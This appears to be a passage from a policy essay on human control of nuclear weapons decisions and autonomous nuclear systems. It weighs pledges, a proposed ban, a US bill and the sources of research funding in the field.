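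Other critics think the danger is real but the pledges are too weak. Some experts quoted by Su and colleagues say the pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons have instead objected in private that praising human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

That objection has already affected diplomacy. When the United States sought support in 2023 for a political declaration on military AI, officials from these countries questioned a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, and the updated version left it out. Sixty countries have since endorsed the declaration. The Arms Control Association says the declaration recommends keeping humans in the loop for nuclear decisions, probably referring to the earlier version.

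Su and colleagues make the best case for acting early. They propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems now, while none is thought to be in operation. The ban might have to cover every vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a government could otherwise claim that a nuclear drone was conventional. Nobody would have to dismantle anything, although some armed forces would lose options they may want later.

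Russia shows why timing matters. In December 2024, the commander of its missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Moscow might therefore give up the option today for fairly little in return, but it would probably ask for much more once its engineers had a working system.

However, whether a cheap measure is worthwhile also depends on how much risk it removes. A pledge that costs a hundredth as much as measure A and removes half of the risk it targets has a break-even probability of 0.002%. If it removes only 0.5% of that risk, the break-even probability goes back up to 0.2%. So the two sides could agree that pledges cost almost nothing and still disagree about whether they are worth a summit's time.

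There is little evidence on r. In the members-only article introduced by War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp call the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi "a valuable first step", and ChinaTalk describes it as "only the starting point". Jiang's proposals build on the understanding, and China's 2026 statement extended similar language to AI in general. This suggests that a pledge can make later talks easier, but neither government is known to have changed a weapon or cancelled a project because of the understanding.

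A law restricting spending would be stronger evidence of changed priorities than a summit statement, because a budget office can enforce it more easily. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would forbid using federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

Pledges also tend to be easiest for the governments that need them least. The United States has secure submarines, so it gives up little by promising human control. The same promise from a country that fears losing its whole arsenal would remove more risk, but to get it, diplomats may have to offer a substantial concession that makes that country's weapons safer from attack.

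### Who pays for what

Singer's complaint about funding is harder to check. Singer writes that "millions of dollars" in grants have gone to research on AI's willingness to start nuclear wars, and "multiple billions" to the wider study of existential risks from AI. The article does not break down either figure by funder or topic, and the billions also cover much work unrelated to nuclear weapons. To show that fiction influences funding, Singer would need comparable figures for research on arms racing, misperception and missiles, which the article does not give.

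The funders of some of the proposals above are public:

| Work | Funder |
|---|---|
| The Federation's 2026 roundtable | Future of Life Institute |
| Su and colleagues' report on governance | German Federal Foreign Office |
| The US–China dialogue in which Sisson and Jiang took part | Minderoo Foundation |

The Federation and Su and colleagues thank their funders without giving amounts. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, said at an event that he had come to see an AI arms race as "way more dangerous than nuclear" (transcript in Brookings, 2025).

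The first row weighs against Singer's complaint. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, but the roundtable it funded produced a list of options that were mostly testing, maintenance and information-sharing. One project proves little about where most of the money goes, but it does show that a funder worried about a speculative risk can pay for work on immediate ones.

All these grants are small compared with what governments spend on nuclear weapons. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over ten years on operating, maintaining and modernising its nuclear forces. Moving grants between topics might change what a few dozen specialists work on, but it would not pay for a serious testing regime. One-thousandth of the US nuclear budget would provide about $100 million a year.
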